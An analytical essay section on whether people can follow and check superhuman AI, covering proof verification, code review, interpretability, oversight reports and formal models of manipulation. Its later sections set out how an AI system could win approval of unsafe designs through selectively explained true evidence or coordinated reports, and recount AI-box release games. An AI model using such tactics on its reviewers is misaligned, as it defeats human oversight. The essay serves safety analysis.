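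Deutsch also argues that if a concept remained out of reach even for someone with unlimited speed and memory, part of the world would be inexplicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. This doesn't follow, because a concept that no human could grasp could still be ordinary to another kind of mind. But the view that such concepts exist is hard to test, since nobody can give an example of one.

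Readers of the forum post also objected that running a program is different from understanding it. One pointed out that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing what they were for. If a computer does the work that a person can't, the person also has to trust the computer.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey if everyone can explain everything. Apart from cases of brain damage, Deutsch blamed culture and motivation. He compared these adults to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want that enough to learn it. Even if Deutsch is right, understanding can take more time and effort than people are willing or able to spend.

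Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both see speed and memory as central to the gap between people and machines. Deutsch thinks tools can close the gap, while Yampolskiy thinks it would be effectively infinite. Premise 3 could hold even if Deutsch is right, because an auditor who receives a new model every three months can't spend thirty years learning the concepts behind one.

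### Could an improving system understand its own successor?

A system that builds a smarter successor faces Vingean uncertainty too, because it has to rely on the successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. This is a problem for the idea that people might only need to understand the first model, with each model then understanding and checking the one it designs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to describe this kind of trust mathematically. Agents "tile" if each one approves the construction of a successor much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same system of logic. The agent might reason as follows:

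1. My successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever our logic proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever my successor does will be safe.

The agent cannot prove the second step, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, any consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. For example, if the logic could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A logic that could prove the second step in general could therefore prove anything, including that every action is safe.

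The agent could check each of its successor's proofs, but then it would have to know in advance what the successor would do. It could also give its successor a weaker logic, which it can prove sound using its own stronger one. Each generation could then prove less than the one before, and eventually the series would have to stop.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle, but these had strange side effects. One method requires the agent to believe that a standard foundation of mathematics contradicts itself. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver discussed a simpler option, which is to limit which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. That would also limit how far the machine could improve itself.

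The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on an earlier observation that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself. One condition is that the agent's separate decisions don't work against each other. They admit that this comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain, and think the theory is a long way from giving practical advice.

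AI developers do not ask for proof that a change to a system improves it. Zhang and colleagues show that a program can, without contradiction, contain a complete description of itself and simulate its own operation. But they also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. Existing self-improving programs use tests instead of proof. These tests only show how a successor behaved in the situations tried so far, and human auditors could collect that evidence too.

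Without proof, small risks add up. Suppose that each model has a 99% chance of passing on the intended goals to its successor, independently of earlier generations. The chance that the goals survive is about 88% after 13 generations, the number completed in five years in the earlier example, and about 37% after 100. A system trying to preserve its own goals would face the same odds, so it might have reason to slow down and study its successors before building them. Human auditors would benefit from that research only if the system shared it honestly.

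## How well can people follow and check the work of AI systems today?

Researchers can test premise 3 on today's AI systems, even though none is a superintelligence, because these systems already do some kinds of work better than people and produce much more of it. If people are losing the ability to follow that work, the first signs should appear where a system has found something no person knew or has written more than anyone can read.

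### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A referee who finished one manuscript a day would need almost two years to finish them all, and a difficult paper can take months.

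A computer can do part of that reading by checking proofs written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code. Lean should have rejected a complete proof containing that mistake, so the withdrawals support the case for machine checking. They also show how an error can spread when a model builds on its own results.

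OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier release of ten results. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised every argument in Lean. The later release has hundreds of results, and fewer than half come with Lean code, though OpenAI says it will add more.

### What a machine check leaves for people to do

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the statement it proves is the intended theorem. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The code lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural number, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would never accept a proof of it.

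A mathematician who knows Lean would notice that mistake at once. Other statements are far longer because Lean's main library, Mathlib, still lacks many definitions. Just stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 extra lines of code.

The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions, and thought the best evidence for them was that Axiom's system had managed to prove the theorem. The proof is evidence because an accidental mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false, and therefore unprovable. But this gives much less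 protection against a system trying to mislead people, since it could choose a mistake that left the statement provable.

A Lean file can also prove something true without proving the paper's main result. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not contain the main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

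Running the check can also require a more powerful computer than the reviewer has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are much smaller, but outsiders checking the largest ones may depend on the company that produced them for computing power.

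These are mostly practical obstacles. Xena pointed out that nobody had yet run all the tests on many of OpenAI's Lean proofs, but had no reason to think the proofs would fail. AI is also making checking easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own papers in Lean.

Formalizing mathematics in a hurry is risky. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. This matters for audits because people will have little reason to reread a definition once thousands of proofs depend on it.

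### Do mathematicians understand the new proofs?

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians really want.

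Many mathematicians share the view, described by Harris (2026) in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. On this view, a correct proof that nobody understands leaves most of the work undone. Harris also co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed.

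People have quickly made sense of some of the most important AI results. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a Lean proof, so computer scientists could have accepted it without understanding it, but researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

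Something similar happened with 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could run much faster than in time proportional to the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that the exponent can be slightly below 2, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. Strengthening a proof is hard without seeing which steps the result depends on, so their work is better evidence of understanding than a successful check would be.

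Both problems were famous, so experts had good reason to read the proofs right away. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release won't get that much attention. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, and the mathematicians advising it called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). So far, mathematicians seem to lack the time to understand these proofs, and nobody has shown that any of them is beyond human understanding.

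### Can a machine's concepts be taught?

Much of what a neural network has learned, unlike a proof, was not written for people to read, and some of it may have no equivalent in human thought. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a good place to look for such knowledge because it became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then to teach them to grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, by which they meant something that helps with a task and leaves out irrelevant information. Their method had four steps:

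1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves, and favoured patterns that used as few of the network's internal features as possible.
2. They kept a pattern only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
3. They tested whether the concept could be taught to another AI system that did not have it, and discarded those that were no help.
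4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's own moves as the solutions.

In one puzzle, most players would continue attacking on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles of this sort, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

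This is direct evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. It does not show that they could learn everything, because Schut and colleagues had removed the concepts that they couldn't teach to another machine. They also looked only for concepts that the network represents in a mathematically simple (linear) way. Comparing four exceptional players with their own earlier results is weak evidence of how an ordinary auditor would do.

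The concepts were also less alien than they might have been, since many of them combined familiar chess ideas, though in ways that break the usual human principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero never picked up those habits. Dropping a habit may be much easier than learning a distinction for which people have no concept, the kind that worried Pierucci and colleagues.

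The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone having to put the concepts into words. That is enough for a player, who only needs to find the right move. An auditor would usually need to describe the concept and know that the examples were representative. This was less of a concern with AlphaZero, because nothing in its training rewarded choosing misleading examples.

### What happens to review when output doubles?

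Software developers have long checked each other's work. A developer submits a change to the code, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI affected this review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

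The company reached its goal. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. He and his colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest was due to AI. The number of changes matters more for review than the reason it rose.

| | Early 2025 | By April 2026 |
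|---|---|---|
| Total number of changes | 100 (for comparison) | about 310 |
| Number of reviewers | 100 (for comparison) | about 150 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it later made 310. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the later 310, more than twice as many. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

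The share of changes that received review comments also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers but 3.1 times as many changes, so if each reviewer had commented on the same number of changes as before, the share would have fallen to about 19%, close to the actual figure. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer probably had more than three times as much code to read.

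This is a smaller version of the problem of the 1,000 agents. The company gave most of the extra review work to AI reviewers instead of finding enough people to do it, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically.

The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and code can become harder to maintain for years before anyone notices. The researchers acknowledge that their measures would miss that kind of damage.

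People read a smaller share of the work, but they still engaged with the part they read. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

This was one company, and its experience may be unusual because it paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helps most. But it had the expertise to review every change and the authority to slow down, and it chose to keep going. The decline in review was therefore partly a choice, whereas Premise 3 describes a loss of ability. The decline could become permanent if developers lose their skill at reading code, or if the code base grows too large for anyone to know well.

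### How much of a model can people explain?

A model's weights are far harder to read than code. Interpretability researchers have tried for years to divide networks into parts that people can understand. The obvious parts to start with are neurons, the small units that each combine many inputs into one number. But researchers have generally thought that single neurons are poor units for explaining a network, because each one mixes unrelated concepts.

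In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports a compatible finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

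If this is also true of larger models, their size would be less of an obstacle to understanding them, because researchers would not have to invent a new way to divide a network into parts. But they would still have to work out what the parts do together. Knowing every employee's job title wouldn't tell an outsider why a company made a particular decision, and a large model has far more neurons than any company has employees.

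In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this as a basis for some of its product monitors. The team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

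This decision about priorities means that one of the best-equipped teams in the field does not expect a complete explanation soon, though it doesn't prove that one is impossible. The translations also add something new to check, since a fluent description of what a model is "thinking" could be wrong in ways a reader can't detect.

### What experts expect to happen to oversight

Auditors have evidence besides neurons. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines where this evidence comes from and how long it might last. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published the report in May 2026. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. It covers five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activity, how it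 stores memories, and training that makes it more honest.

According to UK AISI's report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight techniques largely work on today's models. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" in an informal comment on the report. Taylor wrote that when a model deliberately does something bad, people can usually catch it, for example by reading its chain of thought or because it admits what it did.

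These techniques rely on features of today's models that future ones may not have. Today's models reason in readable text, and they also use text to store memories and communicate with one another. Taylor and colleagues found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They are unsure about each one individually but think some decline is likely unless developers act to prevent it. Methods for examining a model's internals might make up for part of the loss, but only the simplest are coming into regular use.

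The experts disagreed about whether models will keep reasoning in text. Models might instead use latent reasoning, working through a problem entirely in their internal activity and writing down only the answer. If this replaced text-based reasoning, auditors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Developers might be tempted to switch because text carries much less information than the computation behind it. The bandwidth advantage in premise 1 could then lead to the loss of oversight in premise 3 without any recursive self-improvement.

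They also disagreed about how far models use concepts that people don't have, and how much it matters if they do. A model trained on human writing is likely to pick up human concepts, but learning by trial and error does less to preserve them. AlphaZero learned without any human games, and some of its ideas were unfamiliar even to experts. Taylor therefore wants researchers to measure whether a language model's concepts drift during trial-and-error training, and whether the drift makes it harder to build tools that read the model's internal activity. The study of AlphaZero suggests that people could learn some unfamiliar concepts, but showing this for one board game took a research team and four elite players.

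Expert opinion is weaker evidence than measurement, and the people interviewed did not necessarily agree with the report's recommendations. Its ratings of each problem's likelihood and severity also apply only to the period before AI research is fully automated, so they cannot settle what would happen with the much more capable systems that premise 3 is about. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that oversight relies on were weakening in UK AISI's tests, some faster than expected.

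### Understanding, checking and trusting

People may be able to check an AI system's result even when they cannot understand it. If they can do neither, they must either trust the result or not use it.

Mathematicians distinguished between understanding, checking and trusting proofs long before AI wrote them. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tom Hales wanted a computer to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture to convince the world it was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted one of his own proofs checked to convince himself. The team that put Scholze's proof into Lean, a proof assistant, verified and even simplified it without fully understanding it. Mathematicians also rely on trust because none of them can personally verify every result they use. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

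| Field | Do people understand it? | Can people check it? | What does their trust rest on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Some major results, within days; many others not yet | Yes, if there is a complete Lean proof and someone has read the statement | Lean, and the people who checked the definitions |
| Chess | Partly, and experts can learn more | Yes, by playing the game out | A long record of wins |
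| Software | A shrinking share of it, at the company He and colleagues studied | Yes, but AI reviewers do more and more of the checking | AI reviewers, and the lack of visible failures |
| The models themselves | Many of the parts, but not how they work together | Only partly | Tests of behaviour, and chains of thought |

People have a firm basis for trusting mathematical proofs because they can check a proof they no longer understand without relying on its author's honesty. In software, people increasingly trust one AI system's work because another AI system has approved it. If both systems come from the same model, they may miss the same errors.

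Premise 3 is mainly about the last row, and success in the other three rows does little to improve results in that one. A correct proof gives no evidence about the aims of the model that wrote it, and people can't yet check those aims the way they check a proof.

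## Why would a system that people cannot follow be able to manipulate them?

Premise 4 needs a mechanism by which a system gains influence over people because they cannot follow it. The system might control the evidence people use to judge it. Or it might exploit predictable habits in how people choose, which could work even on people who understand the system well.

### What counts as manipulation

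Suppose an AI system has designed a chip and is trying to get a company to build it. If the system shows the engineers test results they can judge for themselves, it persuades them. If it threatens to shut down their factory, it coerces them. Coercion leaves people with only one acceptable option, but they can still think clearly and know what is happening. If the system gives them a false report, it deceives them.

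Such a system could also manipulate people with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also define manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning. They hold that it wrongs people even when it fails or leads them to a good decision. The line between persuasion and manipulation is not always clear. For example, most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the damage smoking does, but many people would hesitate to call the pictures manipulative.

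Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four concepts:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people would raise the reward a system receives in training. A video service trained to maximise viewing time has an incentive to draw people into a long series, because many will finish what they started even if they no longer enjoy it.
- **Intent.** The system's behaviour reflects some process of planning how its influence will serve its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
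- **Covertness.** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves people worse off. This is hard to judge. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia, and people disagree about whether that harms anyone.

Premise 3 is most relevant to covertness. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one rough measure of covertness is how poorly people understand a system's workings. By that measure, a system nobody can follow is covert even if it hides nothing. But people's inability to follow a system doesn't establish whether it has an incentive or an intent to influence them, or whether its influence does harm.

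In practice, manipulation seems to work better when people don't notice it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics and explained what hidden incentives these might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the labels. General distrust may explain part of the difference, since the interface also warned people that the chatbot might be manipulative. The labels also required something that could recognise the tactics, which may not be possible with a system that nobody can follow.

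### Choosing the evidence

People who cannot examine a system's work depend on someone's account of it, often the system's own. Rules against lying would help, but they would not remove the system's influence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a biased party can gain a great deal without making a false report, even when its audience is perfectly rational. The paper's example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same calculation applies to a safety review.

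Suppose 30% of an AI system's designs are safe, and a reviewer approves any design that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The system gains from every approval and designs the tests, but it must report every result truthfully.

Without any tests, the reviewer approves nothing, because each design has only a 30% chance of being safe. With a perfect test, the reviewer approves the 30 safe designs in every 100. The system does better with a lenient test, which every safe design passes and 3/7 of the unsafe ones also pass. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, the results for 100 designs are:

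| Test result | Safe designs | Unsafe designs | Total | Chance that a design is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Each of the 60 designs that pass the test is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the reviewer approves them all. The reviewer does so knowing that 70 of the 100 designs are unsafe and that the system chose the test to win approvals.

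The system can't get more than 30 unsafe designs approved. If 31 passed, a design that passed would have only a 49% chance of being safe, and the reviewer would reject everything. In general, the largest share of designs the system can get approved is the share that are safe divided by the probability of safety the reviewer requires. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. A reviewer who required 90% would approve at most 33 designs, about 3 of them unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would get more designs approved, as long as the reviewer reasons correctly and knows how the system communicates.

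The lenient test leaves the reviewer no worse off than having no evidence, so the reviewer loses less than the table suggests. Without evidence, the reviewer would reject every design and be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the lenient test, the reviewer correctly approves 30 designs and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70 right decisions. The system gets all the benefit of testing. In general, evidence doesn't leave rational reviewers worse off if they know how it was produced, because they can ignore it whenever it isn't worth using.

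Some researchers doubt that this is the right model for AI. When the economist Karthik Tadepalli proposed it in *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), Eric Neyman replied that developers choose an AI system's reward, so they could penalise it heavily for withholding information. Neyman thought the bigger challenge was getting the system to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. But developers can only penalise a system for withholding information if they notice that something is missing, and they may not if they can't follow its work.

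### When the reviewer cannot tell how the evidence was produced

The 60% limit depends on the reviewer knowing which test was chosen. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a model in which the biased party chooses a test and the audience sees that choice before the result arrives. Suppose instead that the reviewer sees the result but wrongly believes that only 3/7 of unsafe designs pass the test, when in fact all of them do. All 100 designs then pass, and the reviewer approves every one.

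Misinformation about the test could cause that mistake, but so could a selection of true statements. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) studies an audience that receives a message in several parts and can interpret only the parts that somebody explains. It compares this audience to a tourist who doesn't know the local language. It shows that the sender of a two-part message can succeed every time if the favourable case has a probability of at least one-third. In the safety review that probability is 30%, which is slightly too low, but extending the paper's method to three parts is enough.

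Suppose each design produces three technical readings. All three are normal for a safe design. For an unsafe design, exactly one is normal, and it is equally likely to be any of the three. The reviewer sees all three readings but can't interpret them. The system explains one, always choosing a normal one, and truthfully says that this reading is normal for every safe design and for only a third of unsafe ones. The reviewer then reasons as follows:

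1. Out of 100 designs, 30 are safe, and this reading is normal for all 30.
2. The other 70 are unsafe, and this reading is normal for about 23 of them.
3. So a design with this normal reading has a 30 in 53 chance of being safe, or about 56%.

That is above 50%, so the reviewer approves the design. But the system can do this for every design, because every design has at least one normal reading. The reviewer therefore approves all 100 designs, including the 70 unsafe ones, and is right about only 30. Someone who ignored the evidence and rejected every design would be right about 70. Anyone who could interpret all three readings would be right about all 100.

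This is the clearest case for premise 4, because the evidence is complete, every statement is true, and the harm comes entirely from the reviewer's inability to read the rest of the evidence. It also requires a rather passive reviewer, who never asks about the other two readings or why the system explained only one. A reviewer who kept count and already had a reliable estimate that only 30 designs were safe could tell that something was wrong after approving 100, even without understanding any of the readings.

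A system could also manipulate people by coordinating reports that they think are independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin models an audience that understands how reliable each report is but doesn't realise that the sender has coordinated them. Suppose a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the sender wants to make the reviewer at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. With one report, the sender can succeed at most a third of the time. With three coordinated reports, it can succeed half the time; with ten, two-thirds of the time; and with enough reports, almost always.

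In the case with ten reports, when the design is unsafe, all ten call it unsafe a third of the time. The rest of the time, six call it safe and four call it unsafe. Any one report is therefore right 60% of the time, as the reviewer believes. But a reviewer who sees six reports of "safe" and four of "unsafe", and assumes they are independent, will be about 69% sure that the design is safe. A reviewer who knew how the sender had coordinated the reports would recognise this pattern as proof that the design is unsafe.

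Levy and colleagues describe their model as a worst case because the audience suspects no coordination. People should suspect coordination when the reports come from a thousand copies of one AI model. But they may not know where the reports come from, and working out how the copies' answers depend on one another could be as hard as auditing the AI model.

Even people who have all the data may need help interpreting them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) considers persuaders who can't change the data but can offer a theory of what the data mean. People find a theory more compelling when it fits the data better. A system with a bad safety record might, for example, point out that all its failures happened in unusual conditions. Persuaders do better when they can tailor a private message to each listener, as a chatbot easily can. Competition between persuaders favours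 theories that fit the data closely and change people's beliefs very little, which makes people harder to mislead but also means they learn less from the data.

The simplest defence is for people to approve nothing they can't understand. In the example with the three readings, this gives 70 right decisions instead of 30. Premise 4 therefore assumes that people keep relying on a system after they can no longer follow it. They may well do so, because refusing means giving up the safe designs too, and this loss grows as the system's work becomes more valuable. The software company whose reviewers fell behind kept accepting changes that nobody had read.

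### Exploiting habits of choice

Even someone who understands a system perfectly has habits that it could exploit. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built AI systems to find such habits automatically. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network's choices over a very large number of simulated games. They then tested the adversary on real people in three games.

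In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward of one cent. An adversary tried to steer them toward a target square by deciding in advance which square would pay in each round, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Without its influence, people might be expected to choose each square about half the time, but the 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary mainly assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unnoticed.

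In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about how a particular person was responding. The 139 participants who faced it averaged 11.7 mistakes in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last game tested trust over ten rounds. In each, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to make as much money as possible, and it played against 209 people. It repaid them generously at first to win their trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at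 random. A second adversary, trained to equalize earnings, played with 155 people and left a smaller gap between its earnings and theirs than the random partner did.

These systems had data on how people behave and control over what people saw, and they didn't need superhuman intelligence. The networks that predicted people's choices had at most ten internal units, and the adversaries were small too. The key-pressing game also suggests that comprehension would be only a partial defence, since knowing that someone has rearranged the symbols doesn't stop attention from lapsing.

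These settings were very restricted, though. Participants had at most a few dollars at stake, and they couldn't consult anyone or look for other evidence. The adversary also depended on data from the kind of learner it was trying to influence. In simulations, the adversary trained on human choices got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target square only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an adversary trained on that algorithm.

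People are also less easily misled than neural networks by small changes to an image. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person barely notices, yet a network will classify it as something else. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes affect people too, but much less. In one experiment with two possible answers, people chose the answer that the change favoured on 52% of trials, while a neural network did so on 85.3%. Nobody has found an input that reliably controls a person's judgement, and these results give little reason to expect one.

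### Older arguments from superior intelligence

The earlier case for premise 4 relied more on the system's intelligence than on people's inability to follow it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI might have. One was social manipulation, which it could use to recruit human supporters, persuade its guards to release it, or influence government policy. Another was improving its own intelligence, and Bostrom argued that an AI that was very good at this could use it to acquire the other five.

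A system may find it harder to improve itself at manipulation than at programming. It can test a new program in seconds, but it has to test a new form of persuasion on people or on an accurate model of them. If progress is as uneven as Cunningham and colleagues think it could be, manipulation might be one of the abilities that lag. On the other hand, a language model is trained on a vast record of how people argue, flatter and deceive one another.

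Yudkowsky tried to show by role-play that confinement would fail. He played an AI locked in a computer, and another person played the gatekeeper, talking to him only by text. The gatekeepers doubted that anything an AI said could make them release it. They had to keep talking for at least two hours, but they could refuse to release the AI for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not bribe them with real money. He played two games in 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later reported three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

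Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are weak evidence about AI, though they are striking if the gatekeepers really were determined to refuse. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. They also knew that letting him out would endanger no one, and some may have wanted to help make a point about AI risk. The two losses show that a determined person can keep saying no. The gatekeepers could also understand everything Yudkowsky wrote, so the games don't test what happens when people can't follow the other side's reasoning. At most, they suggest that people overestimate their own resolve.

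Hinton has compared people facing a superintelligence to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether they want peas or cauliflower. The child doesn't realise that they could have neither. The example shows how someone can control a decision without lying, by choosing the options. But parents have advantages besides intelligence. They were once children, and they control what the child eats and where the child goes. Unlike a two-year-old, adults facing an AI system can keep records, compare notes and ask a rival system for a second opinion.

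### Does more intelligence mean more power to manipulate?

Less intelligent beings often get more intelligent ones to do what they want. Babies wake their parents several times a night, and cats train their owners to feed them. Con artists have swindled people better educated than themselves. Davis uses the example of an elephant and a mouse to make the related point that a more intelligent animal may have no power over a simpler one.

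Intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A baby can manipulate its parents by crying because evolution gave them strong reactions to it, so the knowledge of people that a manipulator needs can be built in instead of learned. A manipulator also needs a way to reach people, and it helps if they depend on it and can't easily check what it says.

This weakens the argument that a superintelligence could manipulate people simply because it was cleverer, but it offers little reassurance about AI systems that talk to people all day. If a baby or a ten-unit network can influence adults, doing so does not take great ability. Systems that learn from human writing and converse with their users already meet most of the other conditions. Greater intelligence could then help a manipulator predict reactions, plan over months and avoid being caught.

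In 2025 Hinton used the example of a mother and her baby to argue for a more hopeful conclusion. He described it as the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and suggested giving AI systems something like a maternal instinct. A mother could easily manipulate her baby against its interests, but she usually has no wish to. The proposal is meant to change a system's motives without reducing its ability to manipulate people.

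### What would give a system a motive?

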